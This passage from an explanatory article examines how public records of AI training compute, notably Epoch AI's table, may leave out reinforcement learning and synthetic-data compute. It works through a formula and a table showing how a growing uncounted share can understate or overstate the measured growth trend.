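Synthetic data is even harder to trace. The breakdown for the Indian-language model leaves out discarded runs and the computation used for translation. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more complete. It lists about 61,000 GPU-hours for experiments, another 3,500 for generating tasks and environments (about 5% of total GPU-hours), and $2,800 for using other companies' models. The $2,800 covers computation on somebody else's chips, and a buyer can't easily convert it into FLOP.

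Developers of the largest models disclose less. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending on computing for research and development when they prepared to go public, but did not list final training runs separately. Epoch AI combined these figures with estimates for the companies' published models and found that final training runs made up only a minority of the spending.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing at the current 5x a year, a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have appeared by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without releasing enough information for an estimate.

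Reinforcement learning does not always change a model's compute entry in Epoch AI's table. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5-32B, has the same entry as its base model, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. LG's EXAONE Deep 32B likewise matches EXAONE 3.5 32B at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The added training may have been too small to change a rounded figure, or the entries may omit it. Omitting it would be consistent with Epoch AI's rules, which put fine-tuning compute in a separate column. R1's higher entry shows that Epoch AI does not always apply that rule to reinforcement learning.

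### How an uncounted share bends the trend

If the record always leaves out the same percentage of compute, every point on the chart is too low by the same distance and the slope is still correct. A rising percentage lowers the later points more than the earlier ones:

recorded growth per year = true growth per year × ((1 − final uncounted share) ÷ (1 − initial uncounted share))^(1 ÷ years)

In a hypothetical scenario, total training compute grows 4x a year for three years while reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% of all operations.

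| What the record leaves out | Uncounted share at the end | Recorded growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 4.00x | 6.0 months |
| Rollouts, with every token learned from once | 12.5% | 3.83x | 6.2 months |
| Rollouts, with a quarter of the tokens learned from | 29% | 3.58x | 6.5 months |
| All reinforcement learning | 50% | 3.19x | 7.2 months |

Leaving only the rollouts out of the record has a small effect unless the developer discards most of them, but leaving out the whole reinforcement learning stage has a much larger one. A forecaster who extended the last row's trend for five years would expect compute to grow 330-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The forecast would also start from half the true compute, so it would be about six times too low.

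Epoch AI estimates 5x growth for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. In this scenario, leaving out all reinforcement learning lowers measured growth by 20%, which would turn a true 5x into 4x, the bottom of that interval. Leaving out only rollouts lowers it by 4 to 10%, too small a change to detect in the data.

The bias can also overstate growth. If a database left out reinforcement learning for older models and began counting it for new ones once it became too large to overlook, recorded compute would rise faster than actual compute. In the scenario, if the database omitted this stage through the third year, when it makes up 40% of operations, and fully counted it in the final year, recorded compute would grow 6.7x in that last year instead of 4x, and the chart would show a false acceleration.
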